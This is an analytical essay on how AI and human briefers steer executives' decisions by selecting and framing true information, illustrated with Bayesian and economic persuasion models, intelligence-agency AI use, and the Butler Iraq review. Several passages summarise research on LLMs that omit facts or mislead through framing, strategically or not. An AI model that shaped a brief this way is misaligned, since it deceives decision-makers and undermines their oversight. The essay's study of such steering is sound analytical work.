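# How AI Decision-Support Systems Shape Executive Choices Through the Selection and Framing of Information

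## From raw information to an executive's decision, and where AI now enters

An AI decision-support system is software that gathers, condenses or assesses information for someone who has to make a choice. Most older systems did one narrow job each. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can summarise, analyse and recommend in ordinary language. It can therefore take on much of the work that staff have long done for the people who run companies, agencies and governments.

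An executive, meaning a person with authority to make consequential decisions for an organisation or state, seldom sees raw information. A president considering sanctions or the head of a company considering a merger relies on intermediaries, such as analysts, briefers and now AI tools. They produce the brief, the condensed document or talk on which the executive decides. Martin, in *ai and expertise*, an essay that the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published under a pen name, calls intelligence "a delegation by decisionmakers of their senses and sense-making". The description fits a corporate strategy department nearly as well. Intermediaries with this much discretion can change a decision without lying, but there is little direct evidence on how often this happens to senior executives.

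### The chain, step by step

A hypothetical chief executive is deciding whether to buy a smaller company. Her analysts have ten findings about it, five in favour of the purchase and five against. All ten are true and, for simplicity, equally important, but the brief has room for only three.

The chain starts with collection, which produces records of the world such as accounts, interviews, satellite photographs and intercepted calls. Anything nobody looked for does not reach the executive. If the analysts telephoned the target's customers but none of its former employees, handling the ten findings carefully later will not recover what the former employees knew.

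Selection is the choice of which facts, sources and options enter the brief and which stay out. In intelligence work, much of this happens before an analyst reads anything. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, software at the US National Security Agency identifies speakers and translates from more than 90 languages, so that analysts can sift millions of intercepted communications and focus on the relevant fraction. After selection, the executive cannot see the rejected material or, usually, the reason it was rejected. In the acquisition, seven findings are dropped at this stage. The executive could query a doubtful sentence in the brief, but nothing there shows that these findings are missing.

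Someone then reduces each finding and its supporting evidence to a line or two. "Customers intend to stay" may rest on a survey of four hundred buyers or on four phone calls, and the executive cannot tell which. Doubts and caveats usually disappear as people pass conclusions, rather than evidence, up the hierarchy, which organisation theorists call uncertainty absorption.

Framing comes after selection, though in practice the same person often does both at once. Framing is the wording, order, reference point or emphasis given to the facts in the brief. "The target kept eight of its ten largest customers last year" and "the target lost two of its ten largest customers last year" report the same fact, but the executive sees only one version.

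A recommendation turns findings and possible actions into a ranking or a single proposal for what the executive should do. By this stage, the executive can no longer see the weights behind the ranking or any options that somebody dropped before ranking began. A chief executive may face a choice between buying a company and not buying it because nobody wrote down "take a minority stake" or "wait until the lawsuit ends". One advantage of a recommendation over selection and framing is that everyone can see it is advice.

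Last, the executive decides, drawing on the brief, her own experience and whatever she learns by asking questions. She cannot know what she would have chosen had she read everything.

Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, describe a four-stage cycle that US intelligence has followed for more than 80 years: collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Handler, Larsen and Hackathorn (2024), in *Large language models present new questions for decision support*, draw on the economist Herbert Simon, who split decision-making into collecting evidence, considering alternatives and choosing. They argue that LLMs raise new questions at each stage because a general-purpose tool can help with all of them. A person who gives an LLM forty documents and asks for a one-page summary with advice therefore delegates selection, condensing, wording and recommendation in a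 single request, and there may be no intermediate draft for a colleague to inspect.

### Steering, and how to measure it

Steering is a shift in the decision caused by selection or framing, whether or not anyone intended it. To measure it one needs something to shift from. The full-source benchmark is the decision that the same executive would have made after reading all the relevant material. For an option A, such as buying the company, the steering effect is then

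$$\text{steering effect on } A = P(A \mid \text{brief}) - P(A \mid \text{full sources}).$$

Suppose 70 out of 100 similar executives would buy after reading the brief, and 50 would buy after reading everything. The steering effect on buying is then 0.70 − 0.50, or plus 20 percentage points. Since the probabilities of all the options add up to one, the other options together lose 20 points.

Nobody can cleanly observe both the choice an executive makes from the brief and the choice she would make from the full material, because once she has read the brief, it affects how she reads the sources. Experimenters therefore randomly assign comparable people to the brief or the full material and compare the shares who choose A. This measures the average effect, but opposing effects can cancel out. If a brief pushes ten people towards buying and ten others away from it, the average effect is zero.

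Decisions also vary when there is no brief. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) had two LLMs act as the decision-maker on company disclosures. When the models reread an unchanged source, their decisions changed on 7.0% of the management discussions in company reports and 5.7% of earnings calls. With summaries from each of four AI systems, more than twice as many decisions changed. Counts of changed decisions need this kind of baseline, because only the excess over it can be steering. Since the decision-makers were models, these percentages don't measure how often a finance director's decisions would vary.

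The full-source benchmark may itself be a wrong decision. An executive who reads nine hundred pages may fixate on one vivid anecdote and get the answer wrong, in which case a good brief would lead her to a better one. The formula therefore measures influence without showing whether that influence did harm.

Much of the research on dishonest AI begins with intention. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) takes from psychology a definition of deception as "a deliberate attempt, whether successful or not", to create a belief that the communicator considers false. This definition includes failed attempts but excludes honest mistakes, however much money they cost. In American consumer protection, by contrast, the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 standard does not include intent among its elements. Quan's *Soft Deception by Design* lists them as a practice that is likely to mislead, a reasonable consumer,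 and a point material to the decision.

The effect of a selective brief and the intention behind it matter at different moments. An ambitious analyst might pick three favourable findings because he wants the deal to go through, and an LLM might pick the same three because they stood at the top of the file. The chief executive would read identical briefs and be steered in the same way. Intention matters afterwards, when she has to choose a remedy, because sacking the analyst might work but reordering the file would not change his motive. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) makes this distinction in its classification of LLM deception, which separates unintended from strategic forms of both omission and "pragmatic distortion" (true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication).

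Research on people found long ago that true statements can mislead. *JANUS* (2026) builds on this finding by testing how LLMs distort information when someone gives them a goal. The acquisition shows how this works. Each sentence in the brief makes a claim about the target company, and the choice of sentences implies that these are the points that matter. A fact-checker who goes through the brief line by line never tests that implication. An intermediary can assemble 120 different three-finding briefs from ten findings. Every sentence in all 120 is accurate, but ten of the briefs contain only good news and ten contain only bad. How much a sensible reader should change her mind after seeing one brief depends on what she believes about the person or system that chose the findings.

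Ordinary quality scores may also fail to show when a summary will change a decision. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians changed some treatment decisions when they read LLM summaries of patient cases, even though the summaries scored well overall on standard measures, including word overlap with the original. Like executives, clinicians are professionals who make decisions from written evidence, but they are not choosing among strategies for an organisation. For executives, the result is therefore more useful as a warning about the scores than as an estimate of any effect.

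### Where AI is already at work

The most explicit public statements come from American intelligence. On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said that in the previous year the agency had run more than 300 AI projects and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts of the speech differ on human involvement in the report. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports Ellis saying only that AI generated it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the agency produced it "without human involvement", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays Politico, describes it as fully autonomous. None of the three gives the report's subject, its readers or any check on it, so readers can't tell from them whether an executive ever acted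 on it.

It was also not the first machine-made product in US intelligence. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, was circulating such products by June 2025. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that "no human hands" took part and that the agency labelled them "machine-generated GEOINT" for readers up to the president, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The label also shows whether a machine analysed the image or only sent out the result. These were imagery products, which may be quite different from a written political assessment.

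Ellis's plans for the analysts probably matter more than the single report. Semafor reports that the CIA will have AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said, but it would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, and triage material for human review. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because triaging material means selecting it, and drafting key judgments means condensing and wording an assessment's conclusions. A tool that does this can determine much of what the president reads, even if analysts still do the thinking.

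It is unclear how much human checking will survive. At a summit on AI and intelligence, the retired CIA executive Wayne McCool argued for letting analysts experiment broadly while keeping unrefined outputs away from policymakers, according to the host's own account (scsp222, *AI+Intelligence Summit*). An article in The Cipher Brief states that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, and it anticipates an ambassador questioning an AI system in the half hour before a meeting. An analyst might not see the answer before the ambassador did. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that the agency cannot wait for a "risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

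There is better data for companies, though on a less specific question. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, through business panels run by three central banks and a university. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. In a typical working week, 28% did not use AI at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. The mean was about an hour and a half, and in Britain and the United States chief executives used it more than their colleagues. Use was also rising fast. In Britain, the share of non-users fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year, so use is likely to be higher now than when the survey was taken.

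Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how long they used AI, but not what they used it for. Ninety minutes of use could go to polishing emails or to deciding whether to close a factory. The figure also leaves out AI used by the people who prepare information for executives. A chief executive who answers "not at all" may read briefs every morning that her staff drafted with an LLM, and 41% of the firms reported using LLMs to generate text. Personal use is therefore a poor measure of executives' exposure to AI, and probably understates it.

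### Three views of what this does to decisions

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM output changed the sentiment of the source text in 21.86% of cases. The researchers then tested 70 people on product reviews. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, readers of an LLM summary said they would buy the product 84% of the time, against 52% for readers of the original review. In the formula, that is a steering effect of plus 32 points. But MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* explains that the researchers sought out examples of extreme reframing, such as negative reviews that became positive, so 32 points is not an estimate of the typical effect. The participants were also only imagining a purchase and had nothing at stake. Alessa has suggested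 that the effect could be greater when the stakes are high. It could equally be smaller, since a large acquisition involves lawyers, auditors and a board who read some of the sources themselves.

The opposing view is that experienced executives discount what they are told. A chief executive who knows that her head of acquisitions likes acquisitions is a wary reader. She allows for how somebody selected the material in the brief, rather than taking it as a fair sample as a naive reader would. Whitworth's case for labelling rests on the same hope, that leaders who know a machine made the product can "assess and possibly ask additional questions". This is plausible, but he was giving a reason for the policy, not reporting a result. Executives also have to discount in the right direction and by about the right amount. The chief executive has had years to learn the habits of her head of acquisitions,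 but a "machine-generated" label does not show her which way the model is biased, and the next version may be biased differently.

AI may also be less partial than the people it replaces. Human intermediaries have careers, departments and bonuses to protect, and an investment bank that is paid only if the deal closes has a reason to favour some of the ten findings over others. An LLM has no such interests, and it can apply the same checklist to every draft, which is roughly what Ellis means by comparing drafts with tradecraft standards. But an LLM can still skew information without having anything to gain. When Alessa and colleagues had LLMs summarise Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which nobody had requested. The people who write a model's instructions may also have bonuses to protect.

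This last view compares AI briefs with human ones, and it allows that AI briefs can still steer. Testing it requires measuring both the human brief and the AI brief against the same full-source benchmark. An LLM that moved the chief executive's decision by 15 points would be steering her substantially, but she would still be better off with it than with a deputy who moved it by 25 in the same direction.

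## Why leaving things out can change a rational decision

A numerical example can show how much selection affects the chief executive's decision about the acquisition. Before she receives any brief, she thinks there is a 40% chance that the target is a good company. She buys if her estimate reaches 50%, which is sensible if a bad purchase would lose her as much as a good one would earn. Each finding is favourable with probability 2/3 if the company is good and 1/3 if it is bad. Given the company's quality, the findings are independent.

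### What three good facts are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A 40% chance is odds of 0.4 to 0.6. Each favourable finding doubles the odds, because it is twice as likely to come from a good company as from a bad one, and each unfavourable finding halves them. If the chief executive reads all ten findings, the five doublings and five halvings cancel out, so her estimate is still 40% and she doesn't buy.

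The brief contains only three findings, all favourable. A naive reader doubles the odds three times:

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times 2^3=\frac{16}{3},\qquad P(\text{good})=\frac{16}{19}\approx 84\%$$

She buys, although everything she read was true.

A wary reader knows that her head of acquisitions always shows her the three best findings out of ten. Three favourable findings therefore tell her only that the file held at least three. That is true of 99.7% of good companies, but also of 70.1% of bad ones, so it is weak evidence:

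$$\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.997}{0.701}\approx 0.95,\qquad P(\text{good})\approx 49\%$$

She doesn't buy, but it is close. If she had started at 42%, the same correct reasoning would have taken her to 51% and she would have bought, even though the full file would have left her at 42%. She can use the selection rule to infer what the missing findings look like on average, but not what they actually are.

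Wariness also makes her miss good companies. Under the best-three rule, no brief can raise her estimate that a company is good above 49%, so she never buys one. The table compares four situations across many possible targets, 40% of which are good. A decision is right if she buys a good company or passes on a bad one.

| What the executive reads | How often she buys | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|
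| All ten findings | 36% | 87% |
| Three findings picked at random | 45% | 74% |
| The best three, as a wary reader | 0% | 60% |
| The best three, as a naive reader | 94% | 46% |

Compared with the full-source benchmark, the brief makes the naive reader 58 percentage points more likely to buy and the wary reader 36 points less likely. Most of the damage occurs because the brief is one-sided. Cutting ten findings to three at random lowers accuracy by 13 points, and choosing the three most favorable findings lowers it by at least another 14.

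The wary reader also needs to know how many findings there were. Three favourable findings justify a belief of 84% if they are the only ones in the file, but 72% if they are the best of five. If they are the best of twenty, the figure is 40%, and she has learned almost nothing from the brief. A chief executive who thinks her analysts found five things when they found ten will buy, even if she reasons carefully.

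Economists have mostly studied readers who understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule, and Little's (2023) overview of formal models of persuasion covers only such readers. The models that follow therefore describe how selection can affect someone who reasons perfectly. Whether executives and other real readers correctly allow for selection, as investors should with biased analysts, has to be tested empirically.

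### When the adviser can say anything

Suppose first that the adviser offers only his word, without evidence. Economists call this cheap talk, because a false message is as easy to send as a true one and the receiver cannot check either. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different decision. In every equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval the truth is in.

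In a version of the acquisition example, the target is worth between zero and $100 million, with every value equally likely, and only the head of acquisitions knows the value. The chief executive bids her best estimate of it. The head of acquisitions wants her to bid $10 million more than the company is worth. Each person's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual bid and the bid that person wants. If she believed exact figures, he would overstate the value by $10 million every time, so she can't believe them.

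The bidder can believe her adviser if he reports only whether the company's value is "low" or "high" and the cutoff is $30 million. "Low" then means an average value of $15 million and "high" an average of $65 million, and she bids those amounts. If the company is worth exactly $30 million, he wants her to bid $40 million, which is $25 million away from either bid. He prefers the lower bid when the company is worth less than $30 million and the higher bid when it is worth more, so he has no reason to lie. With this much bias, she couldn't believe reports on a finer scale. If he wanted her to overbid by $25 million or more, even "low" and "high" would give her no information.

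According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a sender and receiver with the same interests can communicate everything, but when their interests are directly opposed, talk conveys no information. A head of acquisitions who wants every deal to go through will say "buy" every time, so a rational executive learns nothing from his recommendation alone. To change her decision, he needs to give her facts she can check.

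### When the adviser must tell the truth but not all of it

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum. At the other end are disclosure models, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. These models are much closer to a professional brief, where an analyst could lose his job over a false figure but probably not over an omitted one.

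In the best-known result about disclosure, from *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the customer buys more. He can conceal any of the data but can't misreport them. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase. He credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

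Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose the chief executive knows that there are ten findings and that the brief has room for all of them. A head of acquisitions with ten favourable findings will show them all, because keeping quiet would lump his company in with worse ones. The chief executive can then infer that anyone who stays quiet has nine or fewer. Someone with nine will therefore show his file to distinguish himself from those with eight, and so on down. Eventually only those with the worst file have no reason to show it, and the chief executive can infer from their silence that it is the worst.

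Milgrom's proof is shorter than the story. Write $\theta$ for the company's quality, $x$ for the contents of the file and $r(x)$ for the brief. The sender could always show the whole file, so he will never choose a brief that leaves the reader less optimistic than the file would:

$$E[\theta\mid r(x)]\;\geq\;E[\theta\mid x]\quad\text{for every file }x$$

But a rational reader's estimates are right on average, so the two sides have the same mean across all possible files. If one quantity is never below another and they have the same mean, they must be equal in every file. So no brief can mislead her about quality.

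This result depends on the strong assumptions that communication takes no time or effort and that the reader can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Executives have little time and rarely know what is in the file. Milgrom relaxes the first assumption by supposing that the customer can take in only *k* of *N* observations. In one equilibrium of that version, the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable ones, as in the three-out-of-ten brief. Limited space is therefore enough to stop the unravelling, even when the customer is as sceptical as the facts allow.

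An executive also can't be sure that silence means bad news when the sender may have learned nothing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes produce no clear result. He announces good results and withholds bad ones, so his silence could mean that the result was either bad or inconclusive. Suppose an audit of a target company is inconclusive half the time and otherwise always correct. An executive who initially saw a 70% chance that the company was good would still put the chance at 54% after hearing nothing. She would buy, even if the audit had found that the company was bad.

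The traditional remedy is a second adviser with the opposite interest, as in a courtroom. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether such competition brings out the facts. One interested party may be enough if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the issue and about what the parties want. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition does not generally suffice, though it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica, in a separate paper on competition, find that the most important condition in this work is that some sender wants the truth known, whatever it is.

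Limited space can defeat this remedy too. Suppose the chief executive's finance director, who dislikes the deal, writes his own brief with room for three findings. When the file is split five to five, she sees three findings each way, stays at 40% and reaches the right decision. When seven of the ten findings are favourable, the full file would take her to 91%, but she still sees three each way and turns down a company she should have bought. Being wary doesn't help her, because a three-three split is equally likely whether the company is good or bad, and it occurs in about 70% of cases. Two advocates with short briefs can therefore make the evidence look balanced when it isn't. The finance director is still useful when eight or more findings are favourable, because she notices that he can't fill his brief with three unfavourable ones.

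### When the adviser designs the investigation

An adviser who chooses what to investigate can influence a decision more than one who can only select from existing findings. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. He decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law obliges him to report the full result. The judge knows all this, knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the investigation that maximizes convictions, the prosecutor wins 60% of cases.

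The same method works on the acquisition. The head of acquisitions commissions a due-diligence test that passes every good company and two-thirds of the bad ones. He tells the chief executive exactly how the test works and reports every result honestly. Out of 100 targets, all 40 good ones pass, and so do 40 of the 60 bad ones. A company that passes therefore has exactly a 50% chance of being good, so she buys it. If a company fails, she knows it is bad. She buys in 80% of cases, compared with 40% if the test had failed every bad company.

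Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the 40% she started with, and they do:

$$0.8\times 50\% + 0.2\times 0\% = 40\%$$

The adviser produces the most purchases within this average by leaving her belief at exactly 50% when she buys and at zero when she doesn't. Because the average is fixed, a higher belief in either case would reduce how often she could reach 50%. If $p$ is the prior and $t$ the threshold, with $p$ below $t$, the highest rate of purchases he can produce is $p/t$, here 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

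She does no better than if she never bought, because the gains on the 40 good companies cancel the losses on the 40 bad ones. If she could hold out for 80% confidence, his best test would lead her to buy 40 good companies and only ten bad ones. But that standard is hard to keep, because when she sees a company that is 60% likely to be good, it is in her interest to buy it. A rule she cannot waive, such as one set by the board, might therefore be worth more than her own scepticism.

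The crucial assumption, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call commitment, is that the sender fixes the investigation in advance, lets the receiver see which one he chose, and cannot distort or conceal the outcome. They argue that this is a reasonable approximation in more places than it may seem, including medical trials that researchers must register before enrolling anyone, schools with coarse grading policies, and organisations with fixed procedures for performance reviews. They also prove that no other form of communication in their setting does better for the sender, so a wary reader who starts at 40% buys at most 80% of the time. The naive reader in the table bought 94% of the time. The best-three brief requires little cunning, yet it comes close to the ceiling when the reader starts near her threshold. A wary executive who starts at 42% buys in 83% of cases, against a ceiling of 84%.

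Yes-or-no decisions are the most exposed to this kind of influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender gains if the receiver would not already do what he wants and if small changes in her belief would not change her decision. If she instead invested in direct proportion to her belief, no test could raise her average investment, because her belief, averaged over the test's possible results, stays the same. Executives do decide how much to invest, but their staff often turn such decisions into a single proposal to approve or reject.

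### The case for leaving things out

Executives don't have time to read everything, so somebody has to choose what they read. This selection can help under some conditions.

A reader can learn more from a selection of the best results than from a random sample of the same size. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares *n* random observations with the best *n* out of a larger number *k*. The observations are measurements on a scale, such as exam answers or bids, rather than simple pluses and minuses, and the reader knows how the selection works. If the noise in the measurements follows a bell curve, the selected observations lead to better decisions. Extreme flukes are rare under a bell curve, so the best of many results tend to fall close together, and a careful reader can infer the underlying quality from them. With exponential noise, flukes in the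 upper tail are more common, so the best result reflects luck more and selection leads to worse decisions.

Selection by an interested party can therefore help the reader, and an examiner may sometimes learn more by letting candidates choose their questions. In the acquisition, however, selection hurt the reader. A wary reader of the best three findings was right 60% of the time, compared with 74% for a reader of three random findings. An executive would need to know a good deal about her evidence to tell whether selection was helping or hurting her.

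A filter that works for the reader needs a different rule. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, published in September, derive one for a system that decides, case by case, whether to show a person some extra information. Let $r_0(x)$ be the expected error when people decide case $x$ without the information and $r_1(x)$ the expected error when they have it. The value of the information is the difference:

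$$\text{VoI}(x)=r_0(x)-r_1(x)$$

If the system can disclose information in at most a share $B$ of cases, the best policy is to rank cases by this value and disclose in the top share $B$, except where the value is negative. Under this policy, the system discloses when $\text{VoI}(x)\geq\max\{0,\,q_{1-B}\}$, where $q_{1-B}$ is the value that only a share $B$ of cases exceed.

The rule values information by its effect on the decision. Suppose a chief executive is about to see a single finding about a company she might buy. If she starts out 40% confident that the purchase is a good one, a favourable finding raises that to 57% and she buys. Seeing the finding lowers her chance of a mistake from 40% to 33%, so it is worth about seven percentage points. If she starts at 20%, a favourable finding raises her confidence only to 33%. She passes on the company whether the finding is favourable or not,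 so on its own it is worth nothing to her.

Information can also make decisions worse. Giacchetta and colleagues used decisions from earlier experiments to test their policy for choosing when to show people an AI's prediction. People sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent were right about 79% of the time without a prediction and about 76% of the time with one. The policy did best, at about 81%, when it could show predictions for 30% of emails. With blurred photographs, the AI's predictions raised average accuracy from about 77% to 85%, and the policy did slightly better than showing them every time, at about 86%.

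They then ran two user studies with 545 participants in all. Each participant classified 20 emails or 20 images, with AI advice available for at most 6 or at most 14 of them. In half the conditions the policy decided when advice appeared, and in the others participants requested it themselves. On images, accuracy was 80% with the policy and 77% with self-requested advice, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). On emails, accuracy was about the same, at 82% with the policy and 83% with self-requested advice.

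One reason may be that people trust advice more when they have asked for it. On the email items that the policy would have chosen, participants followed the advice 96% of the time when they had requested it and 85% of the time when it appeared without a request. Giacchetta and colleagues calculate that accuracy would have been 85% if participants had always followed the policy's advice on emails. They note that the studies were not designed to show that adherence caused the result.

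This is encouraging for the idea of a filter, but it applies only partly to executives. The participants were labelling emails and pictures. The studies compared two ways of choosing when to see advice, and neither group could choose to see all of it. The policy decided only whether to show one fixed piece of AI advice, while a brief requires choosing among many facts. The policy also learned from about a thousand emails and 1,200 images with known answers. A chief executive may make five large acquisitions in her career, and she will never learn how the companies she turned down would have fared under her ownership. Without many cases with known outcomes, the policy's estimates could be far off. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that a policy built on bad estimates can do worse than disclosing nothing, though only by a bounded amount.

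### What changes when the intermediary is an AI

In all the economic models above, the sender wants something, and the reader's defences depend on knowing what it is. An LLM's selections may reflect its training, instructions from the vendor or from whoever on the chief executive's staff set it up, or the order of documents in the file. Some of these influences could favour a particular option, and experimenters have built systems that do so on purpose. Others don't favour any option in a way the chief executive could predict. The economic models don't include AI senders, so what follows is inference from them.

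Unravelling depends on readers treating an omission as a sign of bad news, so it is the first mechanism to fail when the information comes from an LLM. An LLM may leave out a lawsuit only because it missed the mention on page 412. The reader is like the buyer whose seller might have had an inconclusive test, so she gives the omission some benefit of the doubt.

Suppose the chief executive reading the three-finding brief thinks the AI tool is equally likely to have picked the findings at random or to have picked the three most favourable. If all three are good, her estimate comes to 54%, and she buys. She would hold back only if she were more than about 81% sure that the tool picks the most favourable findings, and few people could be that sure about a new tool.

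An AI intermediary also resembles the committed sender of Bayesian persuasion, because a given model with given instructions applies the same procedure to every file, and that procedure is fixed before anyone knows what the file contains. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, however, the receiver sees the procedure. An executive using a vendor's tool generally can't, so she lacks the protection that even the judge had. But software is easier to experiment on than a deputy. Her staff can run the tool again on a file whose contents they know, or ask it for the case against the deal. This could make its selection rule easier to learn than a person's, provided someone runs these tests before a new version replaces the tool.

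The last difference is that many executives, and many advisers to the same executive, may be using one model. People ask several advisers because their mistakes tend to cancel. Suppose each of $n$ advisers makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$, a measure of its typical size squared, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}{n}$$

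With five advisers whose errors are unrelated ($\rho=0$), the variance of their average error is $0.20\,\sigma^2$, so averaging removes four-fifths of a single adviser's variance. If all five rely on the same model and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is $0.84\,\sigma^2$, and the average of their five opinions is only as accurate as that of about 1.2 independent ones. Adding advisers hardly helps the chief executive, since at this correlation the variance never falls below $0.80\,\sigma^2$. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the advisers share.

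The 0.8 is only an illustration. Human advisers who went to the same business schools and read the same newspapers also make correlated errors, so the fair comparison is between two positive values of $\rho$. But a shared model could raise the correlation without anyone noticing, because the five advisers would still give their opinions in their own words. A shared model would also weaken competition between advisers. The head of acquisitions and the finance director can ask the same model for opposite briefs and argue sincerely against each other, but neither will mention the lawsuit if the model left it out of both briefs. Across an industry, ten chief executives using the same tool could overvalue the same target in the same week and bid against each other for it.

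## What human advisers pass on to leaders, and what follows

The advisers in the economic models choose their findings to get the decision they want. Real advisers also leave things out because nobody can pass everything they know up a hierarchy. March and Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, called the resulting loss of doubts uncertainty absorption. The next person up gets conclusions without the evidence, so she can only decide how far to trust whoever drew them. March and Simon thought this could give people low in an organisation a good deal of influence. For example, a junior analyst who summarises what he has seen supplies the premises on which his seniors decide.

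### How doubts disappear on the way up

Suppose that buying the target company makes sense only if its customers stay, the regulator approves the deal and the factories need no major repairs. Three analysts look into one condition each, and each is 80% sure of a favourable answer. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is

$$0.8^3\approx 51\%$$

Each analyst then rounds 80% up to certainty, so the chief executive reads that customers will stay, the regulator will approve and the factories are sound. Nobody has exaggerated much, but the decision looks safe to the chief executive even though the chance that all three conditions hold is only about even. With five such conditions, the chance would be 33%.

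Britain's intelligence on Iraq is a well-documented case of lost caveats. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons that drew on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials that assesses intelligence for ministers. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led an official review of that intelligence. The review reported in July 2004 that "warnings were lost about the limited intelligence base" when officials turned the committee's assessments into the dossier, as quoted in The Independent. Butler told a news conference that the assessments themselves had contained the warnings, according to PBS (2004), so the doubts had reached the top of the intelligence system.

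The UK government's formal response to Butler, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), quotes him as calling this "a serious weakness". He also concluded that publishing the dossier in the committee's name put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. RFE/RL (2004) reports that he objected in particular to a prominent claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes, a figure exact enough to suggest that someone had measured it.

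The government wrote the dossier for Parliament and the public, while the assessments, with their warnings, went to ministers. The case therefore shows how caveats disappear, but not that losing them changed the prime minister's mind. Nor did their loss require a plot, since Butler found no evidence of deliberate distortion or that the government disbelieved what it was telling people.

Other problems arose earlier, so reading the full assessment would not have revealed them. Butler found that the Secret Intelligence Service, Britain's foreign spy agency, had not checked its human sources well enough. Officials had also withheld a report that mattered to the dossier from the defence experts who could have judged its credibility. He detected a tendency among analysts to overreact to their past errors, which risked making worst-case estimates, "shorn of their caveats", the accepted view. The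 government replied that it would keep its own case separate from the committee's assessments in future publications. It also standardised the way agencies describe their sources and circulated a guide for readers on the limits of intelligence.

### What presidents heard in Cold War crises

Butler examined one country's intelligence before one war. Schub (2022) measured what advisers told American presidents in 61 Cold War crises, from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's, in which the president considered using force abroad. He collected 382 documents, all memos to the president or records of meetings the president attended, with 5,404 contributions from 176 people.

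According to a well-known theory of government, officials recommend whatever suits their department, so diplomats want to negotiate and defence officials want to fight. Schub proposed that departments differ mainly in what they know. Defence officials study an adversary's forces, which satellites and aircraft can often observe. Diplomats study its internal politics and its will to fight, which are usually harder to see. If he was right, a president would hear different facts from each department, and more doubt from the diplomats.

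Schub first sorted the material by subject. He labelled 475 passages by hand as military or political, and a research assistant gave 82% of them the same label. A simple statistical classifier learned which words went with which label, and it matched the hand labels 88% of the time on passages it hadn't learned from. He measured uncertainty as the share of all words that came from a list of 96, including "approximately", "possibility" and "unpredictable". He then pooled each department's contributions within each crisis, which gave him 168 sets of text long enough to use.

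State Department officials were about 60% more likely than others to provide mainly political content. The gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Schub compared all departments within the same crisis. But it remained when he compared State Department officials only with defence officials and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces. Those two groups provided mainly political content in 21% of cases, and State Department officials did so more than twice as often.

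After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, for example, defence officials compared airstrikes with mining North Korean harbours, while diplomats discussed how the Soviet Union would react and how North Korea would respond to an overture. On a scale from 0 (military) to 1 (political), the defence officials scored 0.35 and the diplomats 0.89. The gap was unusually wide, since Schub's model would have predicted only 0.51 for the diplomats.

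Words of uncertainty made up 5.6% of what State Department officials told presidents, against 5.0% for everyone else. That is 12% more, with a margin of error of 11 points either way. The gap was 18% between diplomats and the military side alone, and 38% when each side was discussing its own specialism, though these estimates are also imprecise. The 12% gap amounts to three extra words in a 500-word memo, which a busy president could easily miss.

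The subject explains part of the gap, because within each department, advisers hedged more when they discussed politics. Diplomats also hedged more than others as the subject became more political. Schub takes this to mean that specialists recognise what they don't know. Before the US intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defence officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island, but a senior diplomat warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were still uncertain.

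The departments' recommendations differed much less. Civilian defence officials took the more aggressive position in 30% of the crises and State Department officials in 25%. In nearly half, there was no real difference.

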